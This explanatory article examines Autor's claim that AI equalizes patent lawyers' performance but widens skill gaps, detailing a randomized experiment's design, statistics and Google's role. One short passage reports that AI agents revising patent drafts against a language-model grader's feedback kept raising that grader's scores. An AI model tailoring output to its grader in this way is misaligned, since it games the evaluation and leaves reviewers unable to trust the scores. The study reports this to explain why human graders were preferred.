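# David Autor's claim that AI evens out young workers' performance but not their skill

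## What Autor said and what the words mean

In October 2026 the economist David Autor described artificial intelligence (AI) as "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". On this view, AI narrows the gap between less and more experienced people in the work they produce, but widens the gap in what they can do without it. Lichtenberg (2026) quoted the remark from Autor's written answers in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox*, published in the business magazine *Fortune* on October 10.

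Autor was commenting on his own experiment. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 US patent lawyers for three months, some with an AI writing tool and some without. Lawyers with the tool wrote better drafts, and the less experienced gained most. On a final test without AI, experienced lawyers who had used the tool did better on average than those who had not, but less experienced lawyers who had used it did no better on average than their peers who had not.

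Autor heads the economics department at MIT. He is best known for his work with the economists David Dorn and Gordon Hanson on the "China shock", the lasting damage that competition from Chinese imports did to American manufacturing communities. He is also a visiting fellow at Google, which supplied the AI tool, paid the study's direct costs and employs his six co-authors.

### The remark and the headline

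Autor wrote to *Fortune* that "our results challenge the idea of AI being an automatic skill equalizer," because "only practitioners who already had foundational mental models" improved their underlying skills. A mental model is a person's working understanding of how the parts of a problem fit together, which lets them judge an answer someone else has produced. For example, a patent lawyer with a good mental model notices when a changed word on page two weakens a protection on page twelve.

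Autor's reason is an interpretation that goes beyond the scores. The researchers divided the lawyers at seven years in practice, and Autor treats long practice as the sign of a sound mental model, which is plausible for lawyers. "Only" is also stronger than his wording elsewhere. In *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a Google Research summary from October 7, he and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko wrote that junior lawyers showed no average gain, "their scores splitting into more strong scores and more low scores". So some juniors did well on the test, and they may have had the mental models early or something else may have helped them.

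Some of the evidence for the view Autor was correcting came from law. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (2025) compared students' scores on law school exams with and without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Students at the bottom of the class improved enormously with the model's help and those at the top got worse, which suggested that AI might have an equalizing effect on the legal profession. The scores cover only work done with AI or with no AI involved at any point, so they don't show what the weaker students could have done alone after months of using it.

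In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) was hopeful that AI could bring expert work within reach of more people. In the version issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research, he limited the prospect to workers "possessing complementary knowledge" and called it an argument about what is possible, not a forecast. In his 2026 remark, prior knowledge is again a condition, but for learning from using AI rather than for doing expert tasks with its support.

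*Fortune*'s headline applied the remark to a generation, calling AI a "paradoxical" skill-disequalizer "for Gen Z workers". Autor's sentence contains neither "paradoxical" nor "Gen Z". The article opens with a 24-year-old who can supposedly produce a veteran's work, but Lichtenberg later clarifies that the study sorted lawyers by experience and did not examine Gen Z as a group. Age was not part of the study's design. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), the plan the researchers registered in May 2025, distinguishes "junior and expert" lawyers and does not mention generations.

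Gen Z and junior lawyers overlap only partly. Gen Z usually means people born from 1997 onward, who were at most 29 in 2026. Patent lawyers need a technical background, and some come to law after a first career in science or engineering, so a 38-year-old with four years in practice counts as junior. Most 24-year-olds who plan to become lawyers are still in law school.

Autor, as well as the magazine, emphasized youth. "Young professionals need to beware of the illusion of competence," he told *Fortune*. The illusion of competence is the belief that one has a skill because the work looks good, when the tool did much of that work. "Young professionals" includes accountants, programmers and analysts as well as patent lawyers, but the experiment has data only on patent lawyers.

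### Performance and skill

In Autor's contrast, performance is the quality of the work a person produces with whatever tools are available, including AI, while skill is what that person can do alone.

In a large city, a taxi driver with twenty years' experience and a newcomer will reach an unfamiliar address at about the same time if both use satellite navigation, so the device equalizes their performance. If both devices fail, the taxi driver will arrive long before the newcomer, because the gap in skill that existed before they had the devices is still there.

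"Disequalizer" refers to how the gap in skill changes. Suppose that after three months with the device, the taxi driver has learned a dozen new shortcuts and understands why they work, while the newcomer knows the streets no better than after three months with a paper map. Both still arrive on time, but without their devices they are now further apart than they would otherwise have been. This is possible because a driver with the device can arrive on time without knowing the streets.

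The newcomer in the example has not lost any ability. Autor does not claim in this remark that AI causes deskilling, the loss of an ability that a person already had. A gap can also widen when the people at the top improve while those at the bottom learn at their usual pace.

Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, advises firms to measure performance and skill separately, since a task done with AI tests the worker and the tool together. As the tool improves, employers can learn less about the person from the finished work. In Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* (October 2026), current and former lawyers at Google and Meta said that experienced attorneys in blind tests often judge AI-drafted patents superior to human ones. A supervisor therefore learns little about a junior's skill from a good draft.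 Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, argues that weak skills can then go unnoticed until the lawyer has to work without AI or train someone else.

Skill without AI matters even when AI is always available, partly because people are still responsible for the work. Under guidance the US patent office issued in 2024, which Nordqvist summarizes, practitioners must still check the accuracy of what they file, whatever tool wrote it. To do that, someone has to be able to tell a sound draft from one that only reads well.

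The experiment tested that ability through redlining, which means correcting and commenting on a draft someone else wrote. Autor's remark about "skill" therefore relies on a narrower measure than the everyday word suggests. The final test would not show whether a lawyer who redlines well can also write an application from scratch.

### What a randomized experiment shows

If a firm compared its lawyers who use AI with those who don't, it would have trouble interpreting the result, because ambitious or technically minded lawyers may take up AI first and might have written better drafts anyway. In a randomized experiment, the lawyers don't choose whether to use the tool. The patent study used a random draw to give it to about two-thirds of the lawyers, the treatment group. The other third, the control group, went without it until the study ended. Talent did not affect the draw, so the two groups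 should have been similar on average at the start, and a later difference in their scores is evidence of the tool's effect. Chance can still put more of the strong lawyers in one group, especially when the groups are small.

In this study, words like "improve" describe a difference between lawyers who had AI and lawyers who didn't. According to Park (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, a Korean summary of the study, the lawyers took the redlining test once, at the end of the three months, so there was no earlier score to compare. When Autor writes that experienced lawyers raised their skills, he is comparing them with experienced lawyers who had no AI. The junior lawyers in both groups may have learned a good deal over three months of practice, but those with AI did no better on the test, on average, than those without.

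Researchers cannot randomly assign experience. Besides having practiced longer, senior lawyers are older, have different daily duties and have stayed in a profession that others left. Randomly assigning AI supports conclusions about its effect on each group, but it cannot establish why the effects differ, so the explanation by mental models needs other support.

### Effect sizes in standard deviations

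The study's effects are measured in standard deviations (SD). A standard deviation is roughly how far scores typically fall from their average. Suppose graders use a five-point scale, the average draft gets a 3, and about two-thirds of drafts fall between 2.5 and 3.5. The standard deviation is then half a point, and a gain of 0.34 SD is 0.17 of a point. The unit measures how far a group has moved relative to how much people differed to begin with, so a gain of 0.34 SD does not mean the work is 34 percent better.

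The figure of 0.34 SD is the study's own estimate of the gain for drafts written with AI after the first ten days. The researchers scaled the scores so that the control group, which worked without AI, had an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If scores follow a bell curve, the median lawyer in that group scores 0, and about 63 percent of the group scores below 0.34. A gain of 0.34 SD would therefore move the median lawyer from the 50th percentile to roughly the 63rd, ahead of about 13 more lawyers in every hundred.

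The same gain moves a lawyer up fewer percentile points away from the middle, where fewer people have similar scores. A lawyer who starts one standard deviation above the average, at the 84th percentile, ends at about the 91st. This explains why Google's summary, as Park reports it, translates 0.34 SD into about 10 percentile points when the median lawyer gains 13. Averaged over lawyers at every starting point on a bell curve, the gain is 9.5 points.

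An effect of this size means that a randomly chosen lawyer with AI will have a better draft than a randomly chosen lawyer without it about 60 times in 100. AI helps, but differences between lawyers still decide many of the pairings.

An average gain does not by itself show that a tool equalizes anything. If every lawyer improved by 0.34 SD, the gap between juniors and seniors would stay the same. AI is a "performance equalizer" only if juniors gain more than seniors on work done with it, and a "skill-disequalizer" only if seniors gain more than juniors on work done without it. Both terms therefore depend on comparing the effect on juniors with the effect on seniors, and each effect is estimated from only part of the sample and is less certain than the overall average.

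### Patent claims

For a limited time, a patent lets an inventor stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The application describes the invention and includes claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the patent protects. A rival who stays outside the wording of the claims is usually free to compete.

A patent drafter might have to describe a travel mug whose lid does not leak because a ring sits under the rim. If the drafter claims "a rubber ring", a competitor may be able to sell the same mug with a ring of some other material. If the drafter claims "a means of closing a container", the claim covers the competitor's mug but also every jam jar of the past two centuries, so the patent office will reject it. The wording has to cover imitations without covering anything that already exists. Lawyers also write dependent claims, which repeat a broader claim and add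 a detail, so that some protection remains if the broader claim is found invalid.

Wording outside the claims can also needlessly narrow a patent's protection. Patent lawyers call words such as "must" and "essential" "patent profanity" for this reason. If the description of the mug calls the ring essential, a rival whose lid seals without a ring could argue that the patent does not cover it. Such a sentence may be clear and grammatical, so a reader who does not know how the other side would use it has no reason to question it. Nordqvist says more generally that a polished sentence still causes trouble if its technical meaning is wrong or its scope does not fit the invention.

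This is why lawyers need years of practice under senior colleagues to learn to write claims that hold up, as Park explains. They learn some lessons only later, when an examiner or an opponent in court attacks a phrase that seemed harmless when they wrote it. The researchers separated junior from senior lawyers at the seven-year mark, following a custom of the trade that Google's in-house lawyers recommended. Claim writing suits an experiment because a small difference in wording can have large legal consequences, and other patent lawyers can grade the claims without knowing who wrote them. One quality the graders scored was "strategic ambiguity", meaning whether the claims were as broad and flexible as the patent office's rules of interpretation allow.

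## How the patent-lawyer experiment was run

According to Park, the researchers point out that the patent experiment combined months of real use, a credible test of unaided ability and blind grading by experts, which earlier studies of AI at work had rarely done. Autor and colleagues published the study as National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 35720, dated September 7, 2026. Nordqvist cites a version dated October 7 on MIT's website.

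### Recruitment and random assignment

The researchers invited 24 intellectual-property firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. Those firms nominated 156 lawyers, of whom 133 completed the sign-up stage and were randomly assigned to groups. The other 23 dropped out before the assignment, so they cannot have distorted the comparison between groups, though their absence does affect which lawyers the results describe. The participants may have been keener on AI than patent lawyers in general, because their firms were willing to try a client's software, their employers had nominated them, and they had found time to join. Participants were paid their contracted hourly rate for time spent on the experiment's tasks.

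The researchers randomized lawyers separately within each firm. They split a firm's participants at the firm's median experience and gave about two in three lawyers in each half access to the tool. This produced a treatment group of 90 and a control group of 43. One firm took part with two sets of lawyers two months apart, so the researchers counted the 11 firms as 12 groups in their analysis. Because they randomized within firms, a firm that trains its people unusually well would have lawyers in both the treatment and control groups.

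Splitting the 133 lawyers two to one makes the margin of error about 7 percent wider than an even split would have. In the plan registered in May 2025, Autor attributed the uneven split to recruiting constraints and "Google product user acquisition goals", so part of the reason was that Google wanted more people using its product. The loss of precision is greater in the smaller subgroups. According to Park, 24 of the 91 lawyers who took the redlining test were juniors, and only seven of those juniors were in the control group.

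The random assignment and the analysis also split participants by experience at different points. At a firm where the median participant has 12 years in practice, the less experienced half includes people with eight or ten years, who count as senior in the results. Juniors still got the tool at random, so comparing those with and without it is legitimate, but the procedure did not guarantee two juniors with AI for each one without. Among the juniors who reached the redlining test, 17 had AI and seven did not, which is reasonably close to that ratio.

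### The tool and the control group

The treatment group used InFlow, a then-unreleased writing tool from Google Labs, Google's unit for experimental products. A lawyer could select a sentence and tell InFlow how to rewrite it, or mark a place where InFlow should insert text that fitted the context. A chat function gave feedback from the viewpoint of an editor, an expert or a reader. Another function, Critique, searched the document for inconsistencies under rules the user set. For the travel mug, a lawyer might set a rule that each part keeps the same name throughout, and Critique could then flag a part called a "ring" in the claims but a "gasket" in the description.

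Lawyers could use InFlow either to write text for them or to critique what they had written. Random assignment determined who had access, but not how much they used it or for what. One lawyer might have spent three months accepting inserted paragraphs while a colleague used Critique to check paragraphs written without AI. The experiment's results average over both kinds of use.

Google also changed InFlow several times during the experiment, between May 2025 and February 2026. One change made Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, the default for the chat. Lawyers who joined late may have had a better tool than those who joined early, and any change in the effect between day 10 and day 90 could come from upgrades as well as from practice. Google never released InFlow as a separate product, but moved its functions into its other AI tools. Park notes that the Google Research summary describes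 InFlow as now part of Gemini Notebook. Other researchers would have difficulty repeating the experiment with the same software.

Both groups received optional training material on the basics of AI and on writing prompts, the instructions a user gives to a model. The treatment group also got a guide to InFlow and a library of prompts for patent drafting. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the tool and help in using it for patent work. A firm that gave its lawyers a general chatbot without this help might see a smaller effect.

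Lawyers in the control group used their usual legal software and did not get a generative AI writing tool until their three months were over. The plan Autor registered required them to work without AI "when performing experimental tasks" but set no rule for the rest of their working day. Some may have tried a public chatbot on other work. If so, the two groups' experiences differed less than intended, and the experiment would probably understate the effects of AI, whether good or bad.

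### The tasks

The lawyers had three graded tasks. The table gives the number who completed each task, taken from Park's summary, and that number as a percentage of those originally assigned to the group.

| Task | Planned day | Average actual day | Who could use AI | Control group (43) | Treatment group (90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 10 | 13 | Treatment group | 35 (81%) | 70 (78%) |
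| Second draft | 90 | 102 | Treatment group | 31 (72%) | 67 (74%) |
| Redlining | 90 | 102 | Nobody | 29 (67%) | 62 (69%) |

For the first draft, each lawyer received an inventor's notes and drawings for a fictional invention and had two hours to write five to seven dependent claims and a detailed description, in no more than 1,000 words. The researchers took the inventions from material outside the AI models' training data, so InFlow could not reproduce a patent it had already processed. A complete application is much longer and starts from a broad main claim, which the lawyers received ready-made in the registered version of the task. The exercise therefore covers only part of a patent drafter's work and leaves out deciding how broad the main claim should be.

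The second draft covered a different and harder invention. The scores can therefore show only how far apart the two groups were on each draft, not whether a lawyer's drafting improved over the three months.

Nobody was allowed to use AI for the redlining task. Every lawyer received a fictional patent draft full of substantive and stylistic errors. They had to correct the title, field of the invention, background, summary and claims, and then write five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses.

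The researchers describe the review task as close to the judgment work that senior lawyers ordinarily do without AI. It was therefore well suited to detecting anything seniors might have learned from InFlow that helps in reviewing other people's drafts. Juniors spend more of their time writing, and might have learned something about writing that the task would miss.

The flawed draft was written by an AI model. Lawyers in the treatment group had spent three months reading AI-generated text and may have become quicker at spotting its typical mistakes. That ability is useful but narrower than the legal judgment the test was meant to measure.

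Time could also have affected the redlining results, because on day 90 the lawyers had four hours for the second draft and the redlining together. Anyone who finished the draft sooner with InFlow had more time left for redlining, and could have done it better without being more skilled. But juniors with AI had the same opportunity, and on average they redlined no better than juniors without it.

Under Autor's registered plan, participants were to report their own working time and complete the tasks within one week. This suggests they worked unsupervised, in which case the ban on AI depended on their honesty. Lawyers who had used InFlow every day for three months may have been more tempted to use AI anyway.

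By the end, 42 of the 133 lawyers had dropped out, 14 from the control group and 28 from the treatment group. Ninety-one took the redlining test, the same number that Nordqvist says completed the whole program. The two groups lost almost the same share of their members, so access to AI does not seem to have made people more likely to stay. But different kinds of lawyers could still have left each group. If overworked juniors quit one and bored seniors the other, for example, the lawyers remaining in the two groups would no longer be alike on average.

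### Grading

Six attorneys from a separate intellectual-property firm graded the work. The researchers picked two of them at random for each submission and did not tell them whether its author had AI. Each grader gave a score from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- enforceability, meaning whether the owner could assert the patent in court
- technical accuracy, meaning whether the text describes the invention correctly
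- strategic ambiguity, the breadth and flexibility of the claims
- completeness, meaning whether the document is consistent and has no gaps
- clarity, meaning whether it is easy to read and free of doubt

The researchers wrote these criteria with Google's in-house lawyers, so "quality" here is close to what a large technology company wants from the firms it hires. Most patent owners want much the same, although an examiner at the patent office might value strategic ambiguity less.

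Graders who did not know which group a lawyer was in could still have guessed from the drafts, because AI prose often has a recognizable style. Liking or disliking that style might then have affected their scores. The redlining test is less open to this problem because nobody used AI for it.

The two graders agreed only moderately. The correlation between their scores was 0.47 to 0.59, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Averaging the two scores removes some of the noise. A standard formula for the reliability of the average, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation, gives 0.64 to 0.74. So between a quarter and a little over a third of the variation in the average scores comes from the graders' individual taste and error. With random assignment and blind grading, this noise should not favor either group, but it makes a real effect harder to detect, especially among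 a few dozen juniors.

The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, score every submission, but used its scores only as a secondary measure. *Vibe Patenting* (Vinokur, 2026) supports that caution. In that study, AI agents drafted patents, and a separate language model and a professional patent attorney scored them. The two sets of scores agreed to a meaningful degree, but how closely depended heavily on the criterion, and one scorer tended to score systematically higher than the other. When the agents revised their drafts using the model's feedback, the model's scores kept rising, so a model can give higher scores to text tailored to its own scoring. In the lawyers' experiment, one Gemini model graded work that another had helped to write, so the attorneys' scores are the better evidence.

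### The registered plan and the reported study

Autor submitted the trial to the American Economic Association's registry on May 12, 2025, before any results could have existed. He gave May 9 as the start date, but lawyers did the first graded task at least ten days after joining. Registering a trial in advance lets readers check whether the researchers changed their question after seeing the results.

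Much of the reported study follows the plan, in which Autor specified two rounds of drafting three months apart, the five criteria and their five-point scale, two blinded outside graders, and twice as many lawyers with AI as without. The drafting result therefore answers a question the researchers had set in advance.

Autor had registered a maximum of 350 participants, but the experiment began with 133. The registry field for the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is blank. By a rough calculation, a simple comparison of the groups, with 350 lawyers split two to one, would have had about a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3 SD. For the same chance, the effect would have to be about 0.5 SD with 133 lawyers and about 0.6 SD with the 91 who finished. Adjusting for a lawyer's firm and experience can lower these thresholds, but they are far higher for comparisons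 among juniors alone.

The redlining test departed from the plan more than the drafting did. The plan was for lawyers to redline two sample drafts in each round, shortly after joining and again three months later. In the reported study, they redlined one draft at the end. An early test would have shown whether juniors with and without AI had similar skill near the start. One group had only seven juniors, so one or two unusually strong lawyers could skew the comparison.

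The public plan also doesn't clearly describe a test in which nobody could use AI, which is the test that the term "skill-disequalizer" is based on. Autor wrote that lawyers would critique drafts "both with and without AI assistance", but this could mean that the treatment group would use AI for this task and the control group would not. He did plan to study skill from the beginning, listing the "speed and extent of skill acquisition" among the things the trial would examine.

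The public plan also did not specify the seven-year cutoff, although part of the registry entry is closed to the public. Researchers who can choose among five, seven and ten years after seeing the scores may, even unintentionally, pick the cutoff that gives the clearest pattern. Here they followed a custom of the profession, which makes this less likely. Testing whether the pattern holds when the cutoff moves by a year or two would be a stronger check.

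Autor also planned to collect at least five patents written before the tool existed from each firm, and to compare them with new applications that the firm's lawyers wrote for Google during the three months. Google's patent counsel would have graded these without knowing who had used AI, and the researchers would have counted how many rounds of review each draft needed. The three graded tasks that Park lists are all simulations, so real applications would have helped test whether the gain on a two-hour exercise carries over to work that takes days and involves several people.

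### Google's part

Google supplied the tool and the money, and it also conducted the study, according to Lichtenberg's account of the paper. When Autor registered the trial, two of the four investigators gave MIT as their affiliation, but he is the only one of the paper's seven authors from MIT.

Google was also the participants' client, and their firms depend on it for some of their income. The lawyers knew whether they had received its new tool, since there is no placebo for a writing assistant. Some may have worked harder on a draft because an important client was testing a product on them. The blind grading does not prevent this, because extra effort improves the draft itself.

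The paper also reports that MIT's committee on research with human subjects found MIT "not engaged" in the research. Under US rules, a university is generally engaged in a study when its staff deal directly with participants or obtain data that identifies them. The finding means the study did not need the committee's approval, and it is not a judgment on whether the study was ethical. The public registration leaves the fields for an ethics board and its approval blank.

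Google ran and paid for the study, and most of the paper's authors were Google employees, so it is not independent of Google in the usual sense, though Autor may well have been free to report whatever he found. Google's representatives described the paper to *Fortune* as independent research that Autor did as part of his fellowship.

Google sells AI writing tools, so it benefits from the findings that drafts improved and that experienced lawyers became better reviewers. That interest casts less doubt on the finding that juniors learned nothing extra on average. Google has no obvious reason to want that result, yet Google Research put it in the opening sentence of its summary.

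## Work done with AI: how the gap in output narrows

After ten days, patent drafts written with AI scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than drafts written without it, and after 90 days the difference was 0.38. Park also reports that juniors gained more than seniors. Autor's phrase "performance equalizer" depends on this larger gain for juniors, which is the least certain of these results.

### The drafting results

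If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 SD would move the median lawyer to about the 65th percentile of the group without AI, while the gain at ten days would move them to about the 63rd. This difference is too small to show that lawyers got better at working with AI.

Based on the two figures, the benefit seems to have come early. Lawyers wrote the first draft about two weeks after joining, so they had little time to learn patent law. Most of the early gain probably came directly from the text InFlow wrote and the problems it flagged.

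The figures are uncertain, as a rough calculation shows. When scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference between two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people is about √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂), and the 95 percent margin of error is about twice that. On day 90, 31 lawyers worked without AI and 67 with it, so the margin is about 0.43 SD and the true gain could be from slightly below zero to about 0.8 SD. The margin on day 10 is similar. Statistical adjustments can narrow these margins, and the estimate is somewhat more credible because the results in two different drafts are nearly the same.

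The comparison between juniors and seniors is much less precise. Among the lawyers who finished the experiment, 17 juniors had AI and seven did not, while 45 seniors had AI and 22 did not. The margin of error is about 0.9 standard deviations for the juniors' gain and 0.5 for the seniors' gain. For the difference between the two gains it is about 1.0, so juniors would have to gain about that much more than seniors before a simple comparison could rule out chance.

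Juniors were about a quarter of these lawyers, and the average gain was 0.38 standard deviations (SD). If juniors gained one SD more than seniors, they would have gained about 1.1 SD and seniors only 0.1. Yet Google Research said that AI "lifts work quality across the board", which suggests that seniors gained more than that. The larger gain for juniors is probably not statistically clear from this experiment alone, but it is more believable because several earlier studies, some with far more people, found the same pattern.

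An overall score also may not show which of the graders' five criteria improved. A gain of 0.38 SD could come mainly from clearer prose or mainly from claims that protect more of the invention, which would be worth far more to a client.

Performance includes speed as well as quality, because firms also care how long a draft takes. Autor listed the time lawyers spent on each task as a main outcome in his registered plan. If one lawyer uses AI to finish an ordinary draft in half the time and another spends the full two hours using it to improve a draft, only the second will get a higher quality score.

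### Why AI adds most where experience is missing

In *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from March, Autor (2026) describes a conventional computer as a machine that follows rules and does tasks a programmer can specify. Much of what an experienced patent lawyer knows is hard to specify as rules. A senior lawyer may notice at once that a claim is too narrow but be unable to state a rule that would identify every such claim.

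Language models learn from examples instead. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous collection of text, and software adjusts the model to improve its predictions. Learning what patents usually contain, such as fallback claims and consistent names for parts, helps the model predict their text, so it can pick up these habits without anyone writing them down as rules.

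A junior drafting claims for the travel mug with a sealing ring might write dependent claims about the ring's material and thickness and then run out of ideas. The model's suggestions might include a groove to hold the ring, a ring attached to the lid instead of the mug, and a second ring as a backup. A senior who has drafted claims for dozens of seals would have thought of most of these already, so the suggestions might add three useful claims to the junior's draft but only one to the senior's.

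How much the gap narrows also depends on what people do with the model's text. Suppose that, without AI, a junior's draft would score 2.5 on the graders' five-point scale and a senior's would score 3.5, while the AI's own draft scores 3.

| What each lawyer does | Junior's score | Senior's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Submits the AI's draft unchanged | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
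| Submits the better of the two drafts | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Blends the two drafts equally | 2.75 | 3.25 | 0.5 |

AI narrows the gap in every case, but in two cases this is partly because it makes the senior's work worse. A firm that saw only the smaller gap could not tell whether the senior's work had got worse.

A better model can help everyone and still narrow the gap in output. If the AI's draft scored 4, submitting it would gain 1.5 points for a junior who would otherwise score 2.5, and 0.5 for a senior who would otherwise score 3.5. The blind tests in Law360's report, which AI drafts often won, fit this case. Seniors may also gain because even an experienced lawyer overlooks things in a two-hour exercise.

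### Earlier evidence for an equalizing effect

Autor's 2024 essay on rebuilding the middle class drew on his history of which kinds of expertise employers pay for. *Expertise Democratization*, an unsigned reference article, divides that history into three eras. Before industrialization, artisans such as blacksmiths needed both manual skill and expert judgment. Factories and offices then created a new middle class of workers who could read, calculate, follow rules and operate machines. Later, computers took over much of the rule-following, and the rewards went to college-educated professionals such as doctors and lawyers, whose work required judgment that computers could not supply.

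Autor argued that AI could reverse the last of these changes by helping people with some training make decisions that mostly elite experts make today. One of his examples was the nurse practitioner, a nurse with advanced training who can already diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, as doctors do.

The patent experiment tests only part of this argument. Its juniors were already patent lawyers, so the results show how AI affects differences within an elite profession, but not whether a paralegal with AI could do a patent lawyer's job, or whether that would make wages more equal.

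Early experiments with generative AI gave Autor's idea some support. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 444 college-educated professionals writing tasks suited to their occupations, with payment to encourage good work. The randomly chosen half who could use ChatGPT took about 0.8 standard deviations less time than the rest, and their work was about 0.4 standard deviations better. The weaker writers benefited most, so the spread of performance shrank.

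ChatGPT mostly replaced the participants' effort instead of adding to their skill. They spent less of their time on rough drafts and more on ideas and editing. Performance probably evened out partly because people handed in text from the same source. The gain in quality looks similar to the patent lawyers', but the two are not directly comparable because a standard deviation among professionals from many fields may represent a different range of ability.

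The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a similar pattern in an actual workplace. According to Silicon Canals' description of the 2023 version of their paper *Generative AI at Work*, a large software firm gave an AI chat assistant to some groups of customer-support agents before others. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the assistant with agents still waiting for it. The firm did not choose the order at random, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized experiment's, but a general change such as an easier month would have affected both groups.

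The final version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, covers 5,172 agents. AI Native Landscape, a site that summarizes evidence on AI, reports an average productivity gain of 15 percent, and 34 percent for agents with less than two months in the job. The most experienced and skilled agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. Suppose a newcomer resolves two problems an hour and a veteran three. A 34 percent gain raises the newcomer's rate to about 2.7, and if the veteran's speed barely changes, the gap shrinks by about two-thirds.

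Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found evidence of how the gap narrows. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could suggest to newcomers the kind of reply a successful agent would give. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which an individual agent had seldom met but which were common enough in the data for the assistant to learn how to handle them. Agents needed less help with everyday problems, and the assistant had too few examples of very rare ones.

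Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) then tested the idea on legal work. They trained sixty law students to use GPT-4 and randomly assigned them to do each task with or without it. According to beSpacific, a legal research blog, the four tasks were drafting a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, the weakest students gained most, and Cline commented that AI "made weak performers look adequate".

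AI did not equalize the students' speed in the same way, because it saved slow and fast students roughly the same amount of time. If one student needs 120 minutes and another 60, and AI saves each of them 20, they still finish an hour apart.

Some of the apparent equalizing in studies of this kind can come from how researchers identify weak performers. If they rank people by one earlier score, the bottom group will include some capable people who had a bad day. Those people will tend to do better next time with or without AI, and researchers who don't correct for this may credit the tool. Sorting people by experience avoids the problem, because a lawyer's years in practice don't vary from day to day. This is a strength of the patent experiment, despite its small number of juniors.

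Newer tools improved legal work more than GPT-4 did. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave upper-level law students six tasks and two AI tools. One was o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering, and the other was Vincent, vLex's legal tool, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), a law school magazine, reports that both tools made students substantially faster. Students with AI also did considerably better work on four of the six tasks, mainly litigation tasks, but not on drafting a contract.

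The exact wording of a patent application, like that of a contract, determines someone's rights. The gain in the patent experiment suggests that AI can improve this type of drafting too, at least with a later tool and a library of prompts written for the job. How much AI helps evidently depends on both the task and the tool, and who gains most may depend on them too.

### Work on which stronger people gain more

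By 2026 some researchers were finding that AI widened gaps in performance. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), an unsigned guide to this research, contrasts the AI assistants of 2023, which helped the least experienced most, with newer AI agents. An agent carries out a task of many steps, such as writing and testing a program, with little help. People who understand the problem better get more out of agents.

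The likely reason is that these people must decide what to ask for and whether the result is good. Suppose an agent produces several designs worth between 1.5 and 4.5 points, with an average of 3. A senior who would score 3.5 alone recognizes the best design and gets 4.5. A junior who would score 2.5 alone cannot tell which designs are better, picks one at random and gets 3 on average. Both have improved, but the gap between them has grown from 1 point to 1.5.

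Kercher, a litigator, similarly told *Fortune* (2025) that the most senior lawyers often get the most value from AI, because they know how to write a good prompt and can quickly tell whether the model's argument is sound or will persuade a particular judge. This is one lawyer's opinion, and "value" may refer to time saved as much as to quality, but it seems to conflict with the patent experiment, where juniors gained more.

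The tasks may explain the difference. Kercher was talking about cases where a lawyer has to choose a line of argument. The patent exercise left out some of the hardest decisions, such as how broad the main claim should be, so a senior's judgment could affect the result less.

Better tools could also shift gains toward experts. A researcher who worked on *AI-Powered Lawyering* wrote in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that checking and correcting AI-assisted work had often been slower than doing the work directly, or had led to worse results. This was especially true for highly skilled lawyers and for work that required precision. Early tools may therefore have narrowed gaps partly because they did little for the most skilled people. As models make fewer mistakes, experts spend less time on corrections and may gain as much as beginners or more.

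Some apparent evidence against equalizing is compatible with it. AI Productivity's *Harvard Study* describes an experiment in which 78 employees of IG Group, a trading firm, wrote articles analyzing investments. Twelve were web analysts who did such work daily, 26 were marketing specialists with related knowledge, and 40 were technology specialists with no background in the subject. AI cut writing time by 75 percent and planning time by 66 percent, but the people who knew the subject still wrote better articles. AI therefore did not close the gap, but it may have narrowed it, since the technology specialists might have written far worse articles without AI.

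A study of economists offers more direct evidence of a widening gap. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap*, from October 2026, reports on the study, which combined publication records, text analysis and a survey of 227 economists. The productivity gap between senior and junior economists was wider where exposure to AI was greater, but the gap between those with more and less research support was narrower. The researchers found only weak evidence that AI changed the average number of working papers.

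Both patterns make sense if AI can do some of a research assistant's work but is less help in choosing a good question. An economist without assistants gains a partial substitute, while a senior economist has more good questions to use AI on. These are correlations, however, and economists in fields more exposed to AI may differ in other ways.

Across these studies, AI tends to narrow gaps when a task is short and well defined and the model can produce most of an acceptable answer. It is more likely to widen them when people must choose the goal, direct a long piece of work or spot plausible errors. Patent lawyers do both kinds of work, such as writing dependent claims and deciding with a client which inventions are worth patenting. The experiment's drafting task was mostly the first kind, so it supports calling AI a "performance equalizer" in drafting more than in patent practice as a whole.

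### What scores with AI leave out

Nearly all of these studies scored people while they were using AI. Noy and Zhang's participants, for example, could have produced better writing with ChatGPT without learning anything about writing. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are a partial exception, because they could also observe agents when the AI system was down.

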